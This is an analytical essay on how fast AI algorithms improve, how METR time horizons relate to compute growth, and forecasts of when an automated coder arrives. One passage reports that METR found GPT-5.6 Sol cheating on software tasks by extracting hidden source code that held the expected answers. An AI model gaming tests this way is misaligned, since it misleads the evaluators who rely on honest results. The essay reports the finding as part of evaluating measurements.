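The total gain from 2012 to 2023 works out to 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the two innovations that save more as compute grows.

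The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, so the extrapolation to the 2023 level spans about five orders of magnitude. A small error in the LSTM's slope would change the total considerably, but the two innovations still supplied most of it when Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the slopes by 25%. The total also leaves out better data, which could account for some of the remaining 6.5x gap between it and 22,000x.

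### Measuring how fast others catch up

A policymaker may care less about the frontier than about how soon a smaller developer can match it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, estimates this directly. It uses capability scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, and compute estimates from Epoch AI. For each score level, it lists the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then fits a line through them.

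The fitted rates ranged from 2x to about 30,000x a year, and the highest came from six models released within seven months. The median was 16x, and an average using the author's weights was 57x, which is rounded to 60x in the title. He didn't fully trust either number, and expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 drove the result. He thought their developers had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. The author reran the analysis without the two models, and the median stayed at 16x while the average fell to 44x. The reader accepted that he was wrong about those models but still thought a method with such scattered results was unreliable. But his own prediction for one score level implied a fall of 12.7x over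 the next year.

### The estimates side by side

The table converts halving times into yearly factors. The ranges aren't strictly comparable, since some are confidence intervals and others show the spread between model families or score levels.

| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, image classifiers | Accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5x | 1.4x–10x |
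| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss on standard texts; one level of algorithmic quality for all developers at each date | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.3x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | Capability score; b from Llama families | 6x | 1x–50x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, joint regression | Capability score; b and c constant for all models | 20x | 7x–40x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct matches | A narrow band of capability scores | 10x | 2x–400x |
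| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss; the LSTM as reference; compute at each year's level | 2.1x | none given |
| MIRI, catch-up | A minimum score on the Artificial Analysis index | 16x (median), 57x (weighted mean) | 2x–30,000x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon; b from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | 3.5x | 1.9x–37x |

All the central estimates are well above the 1.26x that Cotra's forecast assumed, but they otherwise differ widely. Epoch AI reports that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' narrow interval widened to between 1.5x and 64x with updated data. The survey's author, who had worked on that regression, guesses that progress is now around 10x a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

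Some agreement may also be accidental. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months: Epoch AI's regression, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about 4x a year, and a figure of about 3x calculated from the prices of open models. A guess and a price trend provide little support for an estimate of training efficiency.

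### Why the rates differ

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the required level of performance. Erdil and Besiroglu used their fitted model to calculate halving times at several levels of accuracy. For 60%, close to what AlexNet achieved in 2012, the compute requirement halved every 7.7 months, a 2.9x reduction per year. For 88%, near the best results of the time, it halved every 0.67 months, a reduction of about 250,000x per year.

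Early designs could reach an easy target with moderately more compute, so better algorithms saved only a moderate amount. Those designs might not have reached a hard target with any realistic amount of compute, in which case almost all the improvement counts as algorithmic. Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months, on which Cotra relied, came from an easy target. Difficulty doesn't explain everything, though. In Ho, Denain and colleagues' direct comparisons, the two highest capability bands showed the slowest progress, only 2x a year, probably because each band contained few models.

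Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier. A follower knows the goal is achievable and may have read how someone else reached it. The follower can also train on an existing model's output, a technique called distillation. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT with 3% of BERT's training compute. Researchers usually count only the smaller model's compute, so the saving appears as algorithmic progress even though somebody had to train the larger model first.

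Distillation can't take a developer past the best existing model in the same way. A forecaster who uses a catch-up rate to predict the frontier will therefore expect progress too soon. If training compute grows 5x a year, a forecaster who assumes algorithmic progress of 16x a year instead of 3x would predict that Alexander's gap of 12 orders of magnitude will close in a little over six years instead of ten.

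When savings grow with scale, the rate also depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider modern mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with ever more compute. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because each larger model gains more from the Transformer's steeper slope. But the same models are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so their efficiency doesn't grow when that is the reference.

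If a forecaster measures b within a family of modern Transformers and then adds a rate of algorithmic progress measured against LSTMs, the forecast counts the Transformer's growing advantage twice, because b already includes the steeper slope.

Developers give the most compute to the methods that worked best in small experiments, and this selection biases the regressions. A regression that doesn't account for the quality of those methods attributes the extra performance to compute, so it overestimates b and underestimates algorithmic progress. In the ECI table at the start of this section, estimating b as 14 when its true value is 10 would cut the estimated yearly saving from 5x to 2x.

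The estimate of b can also come out too low if a developer with weak methods compensates with a bigger training run, as the reader of the MIRI post suspected of Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. A b of 7 instead of 10 would raise the saving from 5x to 20x. Parker Whitfill has criticised Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' regression for assuming that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. By Epoch AI's account, he argued that the true rate of progress could be substantially faster or slower, perhaps as much as nine times slower. Estimating b within model families avoids this problem, but then a handful of Llama and Qwen models has to represent the whole industry.

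### Does time or compute drive the gains?

With the term c · t, modeled algorithmic progress depends only on time, so it continues at the same rate each year whatever happens to compute. Gundlach and colleagues question this. If developers get most of their savings by applying a few good ideas at larger scale, compute growth produces the gains that the regressions attribute to time.

To put this in the equation, suppose each OOM of compute brings m OOM of extra efficiency. Capability is then

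y = a + b · (1 + m) · log C

While compute grows steadily, this looks exactly like progress over time with c = b · m · g. Gundlach and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of m. Efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63% (0.21 OOM) a year as the compute of notable models grows by 4.1x (0.61 OOM), so m is about 0.35. Efficiency growth would fall to about 27% a year if compute growth fell to 2x a year, and would stop if compute stopped growing.

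Compute may also matter because researchers need it for experiments, and an idea that looks good in a small model may fail in a large one. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their forecast that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, so that halving compute growth eventually halves horizon growth.

The practical difference is clearest in the earlier slowdown, in which the horizon reaches a working month at the end of 2027 and compute growth then falls from 0.7 to 0.3 OOM a year. Before the slowdown, the horizon grows by 0.73 OOM a year, and algorithmic progress supplies 0.41 of that if b is 0.454. The forecasts below assume no lag and differ only in what drives the 0.41.

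| What drives algorithmic progress | Horizon growth after the slowdown (OOM a year) | One working year | Ten working years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 0.54 | December 2029 | October 2031 |
| Half time, half compute | 0.43 | July 2030 | November 2032 |
| Compute | 0.31 | June 2031 | September 2034 |
| (No slowdown) | 0.73 | June 2029 | November 2030 |

The slowdown delays a horizon of ten working years by less than a year if time drives the gains, and by almost four years if compute does. All the rows match before 2028. A forecaster couldn't choose between them by measuring past algorithmic progress better, because the choice depends on why that progress happened.

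The historical evidence on whether compute drives algorithmic progress is weak. If it does, progress should have sped up around 2018 and 2019, when compute growth seems to have jumped. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested for a change in the rate of algorithmic progress at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. They found slightly faster progress after most of these dates, but a pronounced difference only for 2017, and they caution that they could easily have missed a smaller change with their data.

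More recent evidence counts against the idea that algorithmic gains depend mainly on the size of the final training run. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved during a year when training compute hardly grew, and suggests that better data explains this more easily than scale does. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test datasets, and their study stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. However, that year's improvement is little evidence against the idea that gains depend on experimental compute, because the leading laboratories' total spending on compute kept rising fast.

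The answer matters even more if AI systems take over much of AI research. If progress comes from research effort, millions of automated researchers could speed it up without larger training runs, and capabilities could improve faster even while compute growth slows. If it comes from scale, the automated researchers would soon run short of compute. Epoch AI's analysis leans towards a strong compute bottleneck but doesn't treat this as ruling out such an acceleration. Automated researchers might find methods that save a lot of compute at any scale, or improve the training data, though the gains from better data may also depend on compute.

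## Tying METR's time horizon to compute growth

METR's best-known chart plots time horizons against release dates. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a forum post from 2025, replaces the dates with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. On logarithmic scales, the fitted line has a slope of 0.694, so models with ten times the compute have horizons about five times as long. The fit is loose, with compute accounting for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.73). A line fitted to just four GPT models matches its data much better and has a slope of 0.509, which corresponds to a horizon 3.2 times as long for ten times the compute.

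The "kind of" in the post's title refers to algorithmic progress. Qwen2 72B took about as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon. The slope therefore combines the effects of compute and better methods, which the data can't separate, according to the post. The trends in horizon and compute over time would alone have given nearly the same slope. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), METR's original paper on the measure, found that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, or 0.53 OOM a year. Dividing that by 0.7 OOM of compute a year gives 0.76.

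The post estimates that 500,000 of Nvidia's GB300 units, running for a year, could perform 10^31 FLOP, enough for a horizon of 2.5 months. A horizon of 100 years would take about 10^35 FLOP. These figures hold only if algorithms keep improving by the same amount for each order of magnitude of compute. If algorithms improve with time instead, a developer who waits needs less compute. One commenter objected that progress would slow but not stop if compute were frozen.

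Other comments concern the data. Release date predicted the horizon better than compute did, and a commenter who had helped choose METR's models attributed this partly to the fact that they were all frontier models. Two models trained with reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lie above the GPT line, so total compute may not reflect an important difference in how developers used it. Epoch AI had no compute estimates for o1, o3 and several other leading models, and METR had no horizons for models such as Grok and Llama.

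### Why horizon growth might be proportional to compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues offer a reason why the mixed slope might be the right one for forecasting. In their model, published in November 2025, compute also pays for the experiments that produce better algorithms. It has two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is the multiplier for algorithmic progress, so A · C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation comes from the economics of research. E is the compute that a developer uses for experiments, λ sets how strongly experiments speed up progress, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. (E and β had other meanings in the Chinchilla law.)

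Taking the logarithm of the first equation and differentiating it gives

growth of Y = b · (growth of C + growth of A)

Here b is the percentage increase in the horizon for 1% more training compute, the same slope as in the alignment equation. Dividing the second equation by A gives

growth of A = k · E^λ / A^β

More experimental compute speeds up algorithmic progress, and past progress slows it down. With E growing steadily, the two effects balance when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. Algorithms then improve at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of the developer's research and development (R&D) compute, the result is

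growth of Y = b · (1 + λ/β) · growth of R&D compute

Proportionality still requires b to stay constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer this from history, since horizons and compute both grew at constant rates between 2019 and 2025, which the equation allows only if b didn't change. A constant b makes F a power law. They assume that it will remain one, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth:

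future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) · future compute growth

The ratio needs no level offset because constant factors don't affect growth rates. If every compute estimate were three times too high, compute would still grow at the same rate. The forecaster doesn't have to separate b from λ/β either, because the ratio already contains their product. The horizon data also give better estimates of slopes than of levels. Kwa and colleagues trust their trend more than any single model's horizon, since a set of tasks that happens to be too easy raises every model's score together.

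Forecasting when AI will reach a milestone requires a starting level as well as a growth rate. In one of Kwa and colleagues' experiments, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's code as the people who maintained it. Measuring task length by the maintainers' times instead of the contractors' would lower the horizon by 0.7 to 1.3 orders of magnitude (OOM). If the horizon grows by 0.53 OOM a year, this would move the forecast date back by 1.3 to 2.4 years.

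### Delay, labour and the split of compute

The proportional rule leaves out the lag between obtaining compute and releasing a model. It also leaves out the time algorithmic progress takes to settle at a new rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the half-life of this adjustment is on the order of months while compute grows fast, and somewhat longer after a slowdown.

The second equation shows how much the adjustment matters. If compute growth halves, λ is 1 and λ/β is 0.95 (an estimate for OpenAI that the paper cites), algorithms keep improving faster than the rule predicts until progress settles, and A ends up 1.9 times as high as under the rule. With b at 0.454, the horizon is then about 35% longer than predicted. If the horizon had been growing by 0.53 OOM a year before the slowdown, distant milestones arrive about six months earlier than the rule predicts.

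The assumption about research labour is stronger. The main model leaves labour out and includes only experimental compute, so it treats compute as the bottleneck. Whitfill and colleagues call this plausible but say they chose it mainly because it simplifies the result. An appendix adds labour to the second equation, with weights of about two-thirds for labour and one-third for compute. OpenAI's staff has grown by about 1.6x a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. If hiring slowed along with compute, as it might when investors pull back, the fall would again be 50%.

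The assumption that training and experiments each keep a constant share of compute may be harder to defend. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the model, because the laboratory first has to wait for data centres, then power plants and eventually chip factories. Growth in total compute should therefore slow first. Laboratories could keep increasing training compute by 5x a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of the total.

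Suppose training starts at a tenth of R&D compute and grows 5x a year while the total grows 2.5x. With λ/β at 0.95, the horizon at first grows by 0.47 OOM a year, a third faster than the 0.35 the proportional rule gives. But training's share of the total doubles every year, reaching 40% after two years and 80% after three. The horizon's growth therefore still slows, only later than growth in total compute would suggest.

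### The test on Llama and Qwen

If b is constant, models trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes. Model families trained with different algorithms should have parallel lines. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and they also ran METR's tasks directly on Llama, though less carefully than METR usually does.

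This gave 30 data points over about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after removing differences in level between families and benchmarks (R² = 0.906).

The horizons levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which gave the small models far more data per parameter than the large ones. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this with the Chinchilla scaling law. They calculated each model's loss from its size and data, then calculated the least compute that could have reached that loss with the best split between size and data.

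With the corrected Chinchilla constants and 16 trillion tokens, the figure for the 8-billion-parameter Llama falls from 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP to about 1.3 × 10^23. The figure for the 405-billion-parameter model falls only from 3.9 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^25. The adjustment stretches the lower part of the curve most, which straightens it, and the shared-slope R² rises to 0.949.

The result supports a nearly constant b over the range tested. Whitfill and colleagues note that it doesn't favor their model over others with a constant b, which predict the same lines. It also doesn't test the second equation, because algorithms don't change within a family. If algorithmic progress depended only on the calendar, the Llama and Qwen lines would look the same, but a compute slowdown would have a much smaller effect. The 30 points also amount to fewer than 30 independent observations, because the same models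 appear on several benchmarks.

Some curvature remained after the correction. When Whitfill and colleagues let b fall as compute grows, the R² rose to 0.972 and the forecast delays became much longer. The slowdown described below then delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. They therefore regard their main delays, which hold b constant, as a lower bound if returns are diminishing and an upper bound if returns are increasing.

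There is an argument for increasing returns too. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) points out that artificial general intelligence would arguably have an infinite time horizon, so horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Under a power law, no finite amount of compute gives an infinite horizon.

### The forecast under OpenAI's 2025 plan

For the forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used data only on OpenAI, the developer with the most data available on both horizons and compute. They estimated its R&D spending for 2018 to 2025 from tax filings and Epoch AI's figures, leaving out the cost of serving users. To convert dollars to FLOP, they guessed which chips OpenAI had used, what it had paid for them and how efficiently it had used them. Estimated compute grew about as fast as the time horizon, so the ratio of their past growth rates was close to 1.

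For future spending, they used OpenAI's own projection to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that spending would then keep growing at the projection's final-year rate. They also assumed that the compute a dollar buys would keep increasing at its 2018–2025 rate. On this path, compute growth slows from about 2028.

A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute stays on trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled about as fast. The 80% horizon therefore needs more doublings to reach one month, and the extra ones come after the slowdown begins, when each takes longer.

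The two delays also give a rough estimate of that slower rate. A fivefold gap is 0.7 OOM, which takes 1.3 years to cover at the old rate of 0.53 OOM a year. The slowdown adds three years, the difference between the seven-year and four-year delays. Covering 0.7 OOM in 4.3 years works out to 0.16 OOM a year, a little under a third of the old rate.

Without a slowdown, the choice of threshold matters less. In *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, one of METR's researchers finds that raising it from 50% to 80% shifts an extrapolation of the long-run trend by around a year.

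### What the 2026 measurements change

Estimated horizons have grown faster since the forecast than the long-run trend implied. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. At one doubling every 207 days, the horizon would have reached about 5.5 hours by then. But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the estimate is still consistent with the old trend.

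GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is even harder to estimate. In June, METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the horizon ranges from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the cheating. METR doesn't consider any of these values reliable. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

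The table shows a simplified version of the forecast, restarted from these measurements. This version assumes that the horizon grows by 0.53 OOM a year until the end of 2027 and by 0.16 OOM a year afterwards.

| Starting model | Starting 50% horizon | Date of a one-month horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1 hour | 2032 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, low end | 5 hours | Early 2031 |
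| Claude Opus 4.6, central estimate | 12 hours | Autumn 2028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high end | 66 hours | Late 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, lowest estimate | 11.3 hours | Spring 2030 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, highest estimate | Over 270 hours | Already reached |

The first row is within about a year of the published 2033 date, so the simplification isn't badly off. Higher starting points make the date several years earlier, a bigger shift than on a steady trend, because the horizon covers more of the distance before growth slows. The date therefore depends mostly on the starting level, which the growth ratio calculation could leave out.

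The ratio itself may also have changed. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, horizons have grown about 10x a year since a speed-up in 2024, while compute had historically grown 3x to 4x. That would make the new ratio almost twice the old one. If it lasted, horizons would grow almost twice as fast after the same slowdown in compute as they would under the old ratio. The post predicts that the pace will fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending.

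A jump in a single model's time horizon needn't break the proportionality either. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, and Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* offers an unusually large increase in training compute as one possible explanation for the leap.

The forecast for 80% reliability has probably moved less. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6 stands out on the 50% chart but lies close to a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 on the 80% chart. One suggested that noise had inflated the recent 50% estimates.

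### What OpenAI's larger plans change

OpenAI has also raised its planned compute spending. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company gave investors a figure of $600 billion in February and $856 billion in a July presentation. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, the $856 billion covers all computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. It therefore includes the cost of serving customers, which Whitfill and colleagues leave out.

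More spending brings the forecast dates forward, by an amount that depends on when the money is spent. If OpenAI's R&D compute were 43% higher than planned in every year of the plan, it would be 0.15 OOM higher but would grow no faster afterwards. At a ratio of 1 between horizon growth and compute growth, the horizon would also be 0.15 OOM longer, which brings milestones forward by about a year at the slower rate. The effect lasts only if spending keeps growing after 2028.

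The only yearly research figures available suggest that it won't, though the source is weak. Instapundit's *HEY, BIG SPENDER*, a blog post quoting a press report, puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at just over $25 billion in 2026 and $121 billion in 2028, or growth of 2.2x a year. Spending then rises only slightly in 2029 and falls in 2030. With flat spending, compute could grow only as fast as hardware gets cheaper. At Epoch AI's rate of 49% more performance per dollar each year, that is 0.17 OOM a year, almost the same as the slow rate in the forecast. The spending figures come from a projection with lower revenue for 2030 than the July presentation, so OpenAI may since have raised its research budget too.

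### When AI does the research

The proportionality would fail if AI systems did enough of the research to speed up algorithmic progress without a matching increase in compute. In the extreme case, which researchers call a software-only singularity, AI improves AI in a self-reinforcing loop on existing chips. The second equation rules this out by assumption, because it does not include labour, human or artificial. Whitfill and colleagues claim accuracy only if compute is the bottleneck, or until such a loop begins.

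In their version with labour, the rule would weaken well before that point. If compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year and staff by 1.6x, the horizon grows by 0.48 OOM a year. If AI assistance made the effective research workforce grow 10x a year instead, the horizon would grow by 0.71 OOM a year. Halving compute growth would then reduce this to 0.50, slightly above the original 0.48. A forecaster who multiplied the old ratio of horizon growth to compute growth by the new compute growth would predict half that rate.

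In November 2026, METR reported signs of such a change at Anthropic after spending 11 weeks with the company's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. Its best guess, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

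The finding counts against a fixed ratio between capability growth and compute growth, but outsiders can't check most of it because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind the 80% figure. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said that the size of the effect is hard to determine. The scores are also index points from one company, and horizon growth need not double when their growth does.

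*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* had already advised against extending the trend much past one working month, because by then AI would be automating significant parts of AI research. Whitfill and colleagues' 2033 date for a one-month horizon requires compute to remain the bottleneck until AI reaches that limit.

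## Effective compute and the shape of the time-horizon curve

Whitfill and colleagues assume that AI doesn't speed up its own development before it reaches the target capability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario of very fast AI progress, *AI 2027*, drops that assumption in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, released in December 2025. As in Cotra's forecast, AI reaches a milestone when effective compute reaches a required level, but this model bases that level on a benchmark instead of the brain. The developers extend METR's time-horizon trend to the horizon they think the milestone needs, then work out how much effective compute that would take.

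The milestone is an automated coder, an AI that could replace a leading laboratory's entire coding staff. If today's laboratory replaced its human coders with this AI and used 5% of its compute to run it, research would go as fast as it would with human coders who had no AI help.

### From release dates to a compute requirement

METR's chart plots time horizons against release dates, so the developers first replace the dates with effective compute. They estimate its level at each date by simulating how it would have grown with only human researchers. Then they extend the curve of horizon against effective compute until it reaches the required horizon. Users who doubt that a model with that horizon could do the whole job can add a gap in effective compute beyond that point.

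The result is the level at which AI can do all coding tasks. Below that level, the share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, which the developers adjust to match their estimate of how much AI helps coders today. As the simulation runs forward, human and AI coders, together with compute for experiments, improve the algorithms. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which lets AI do more of the coding.

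The time horizon affects only the requirement. One of the developers wrote in the comments that the requirement could come from biological anchors instead, as it does in Davidson's model and GATE. He added that he would have liked to use several methods.

Suppose effective compute grows 13x a year, or 1.11 orders of magnitude (OOM), and the time horizon doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 0.42 OOM of effective compute. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 42 minutes, and reaching a working year (12 working months) would take 11.5 more doublings. If every doubling takes the same amount of effective compute, that requires 4.8 OOM more.

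However, the curve's horizontal axis, effective compute, is also partly an assumption, because nobody observes it directly. Training compute can be measured, but the multiplier for better algorithms depends on an uncertain estimate, described earlier, of how fast they improve. Defining effective compute also requires a measure of capability, because the definition compares how much compute old and new methods need to perform equally well.

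### How much easier each doubling gets

The developers multiply the amount of effective compute needed to double the time horizon by a parameter d, the doubling difficulty growth factor, after each doubling. With d = 1, every doubling takes the same amount, and the horizon grows exponentially in steady conditions. With d = 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less than the one before, so growth is superexponential, meaning that the growth rate rises. If d is above 1, each doubling takes more than the one before.

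If effective compute grows steadily and the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

T · (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

For d below 1, this sum has a limit of T / (1 − d) however large n becomes. The horizon then becomes infinite at a definite date. With a first doubling of 5.5 months, which was the developers' median in December 2025, the years needed from 42 minutes are:

| Factor d | One working year | Three working years | 125 working years | Infinite horizon |
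| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.05 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 13.4 | Never |
| 1.00 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 8.5 | Never |
| 0.95 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.90 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4.6 |

The range of thresholds in the table reflects a disagreement between two of the model's developers. Daniel Kokotajlo originally required a horizon of three years, and Eli Lifland used about 125 years. On an exponential curve, requiring 125 years instead of one makes the predicted date 3.2 years later. At d = 0.9, it is only eight months later. How much the threshold matters therefore depends on d, which nobody has measured.

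Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original time-horizon paper, reports that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That range is wider than the table's because compute growth slows over time in the full model, which further delays late doublings. The effect varies with the other settings. When Kokotajlo replaced his superexponential curve with an exponential one, the automated coder's arrival moved back five years, to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, closer to the recent trend, the exponential curve gave 2030.

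#### The argument for a superexponential curve

The developers base their case on METR's point that AGI would arguably have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. A forecaster could instead expect a sudden jump at an unknown date, but Kokotajlo points out that averaging over the possible dates would still produce a fairly smooth rise.

This argument is about the scale on which METR measures capability, so it establishes less than it seems to. An AI's horizon goes from finite to infinite when the AI goes from slightly worse than people at very long tasks to slightly better, which may take only a small increase in effective compute. The horizon can therefore rise sharply without any acceleration in the underlying capability. Whether this brings the automated coder closer depends on the horizon an automated coder needs, and a forecaster who changes the shape of the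 curve may have to change that threshold too. Kokotajlo accepts this, and wasn't sure that he should keep his other parameters fixed in the exponential run, since an exponential trend implies a different interpretation of the horizon.

It is unclear what a very long horizon means. In a note for METR, Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with no feedback. He thinks the question has no right answer because METR's tasks involve no such exchanges with people. He also thinks horizons of three years and 125 years are both far longer than an AI would need to automate most coding. Another commenter defended the high numbers as an allowance for tacit knowledge, the unwritten familiarity with a project that METR's self-contained tasks don't require.

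#### Different settings, same requirement

Kwa noticed that the difficulty factor also changed how long the model took to get from an automated coder to superintelligence. One of the developers suspected that this was only because the automated coder arrived later, when compute grows more slowly. To check, he raised d to 0.99, which put the automated coder in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. He then reset d and lengthened the current doubling time to 9.5 months, which gave almost the same dates, December 2039 and February 2044.

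The two settings describe very different curves but lead to about the same requirement, and the rest of the model uses little else from the horizon data. (He added that the requirement also affects the steepness of the automation curve, so the starting date may not be the whole explanation.) Knowing when the automated coder arrived would therefore not show which curve was right, but measuring horizons before then could, since they have recently doubled much faster than every 9.5 months.

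### What moved the forecast

The AI Futures Project's December model had already moved its forecast considerably later. Its April 2025 model, with Lifland's median parameters, forecast a slightly stronger milestone, called a superhuman coder, for January 2027 with a superexponential curve and September 2028 with an exponential one. The December model forecast its milestone for December 2031.

Of the five-year difference from the superexponential version, the developers attribute about one year to new parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon. Another two years come from AI speeding up AI research less before the milestone. The old model had ignored that algorithmic improvements get harder to find, and it contained a bug. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added a year, and so did including the compute needed for experiments. As the developers say, changes to the model mattered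 more than new measurements.

In early 2026, the measurements mattered more. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had switched to METR's newer set of tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

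By a rough estimate from the formula above, the shorter doubling time mattered more than the lower horizon requirement. At d = 0.9, starting from 42 minutes, shortening the first doubling from 5.5 to 4 months cuts the wait for a three-year horizon from 41 months to 30. Lowering the requirement to one year cuts it by another two months. On an exponential curve, the shorter doubling time cuts the wait from 72 months to 52, and the lower requirement cuts it by another six.

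#### Adding anchors

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project conceded that the time horizon had "huge weaknesses" as an anchor. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve. The developers added two other ways to set the requirement and now combine all three.

Their favourite measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a laboratory's software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is currently 2x, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that uplift will be 20x when the automated coder arrives. The excess has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

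The choice of threshold matters much less for uplift than for the time horizon. Using the 32x uplift implied by the full model instead of 20x would add less than four months. Going from a one-year time horizon to 125 years takes seven doublings, which is more than two years at four months per doubling.

The current level is much less certain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thinks the result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the true value today were 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, the excess would need almost nine doublings and the date would slip to spring 2030. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated an average of 4x, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027.

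The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys show uplift rising from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the excess over 1x doubled about every two months. The developers lengthen this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. But the two figures are hard to compare, because the earlier one is a median for 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them, though a constant bias would affect the doubling time less than the level of uplift.

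The third anchor is the revenue of the leading AI company. So far it has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and the developers extend that relation to estimate revenue at the milestone. Here they return to the simplest form of the alignment equation, in which they treat the ECI as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. The ECI is currently 161 and rising by 15 points a year.

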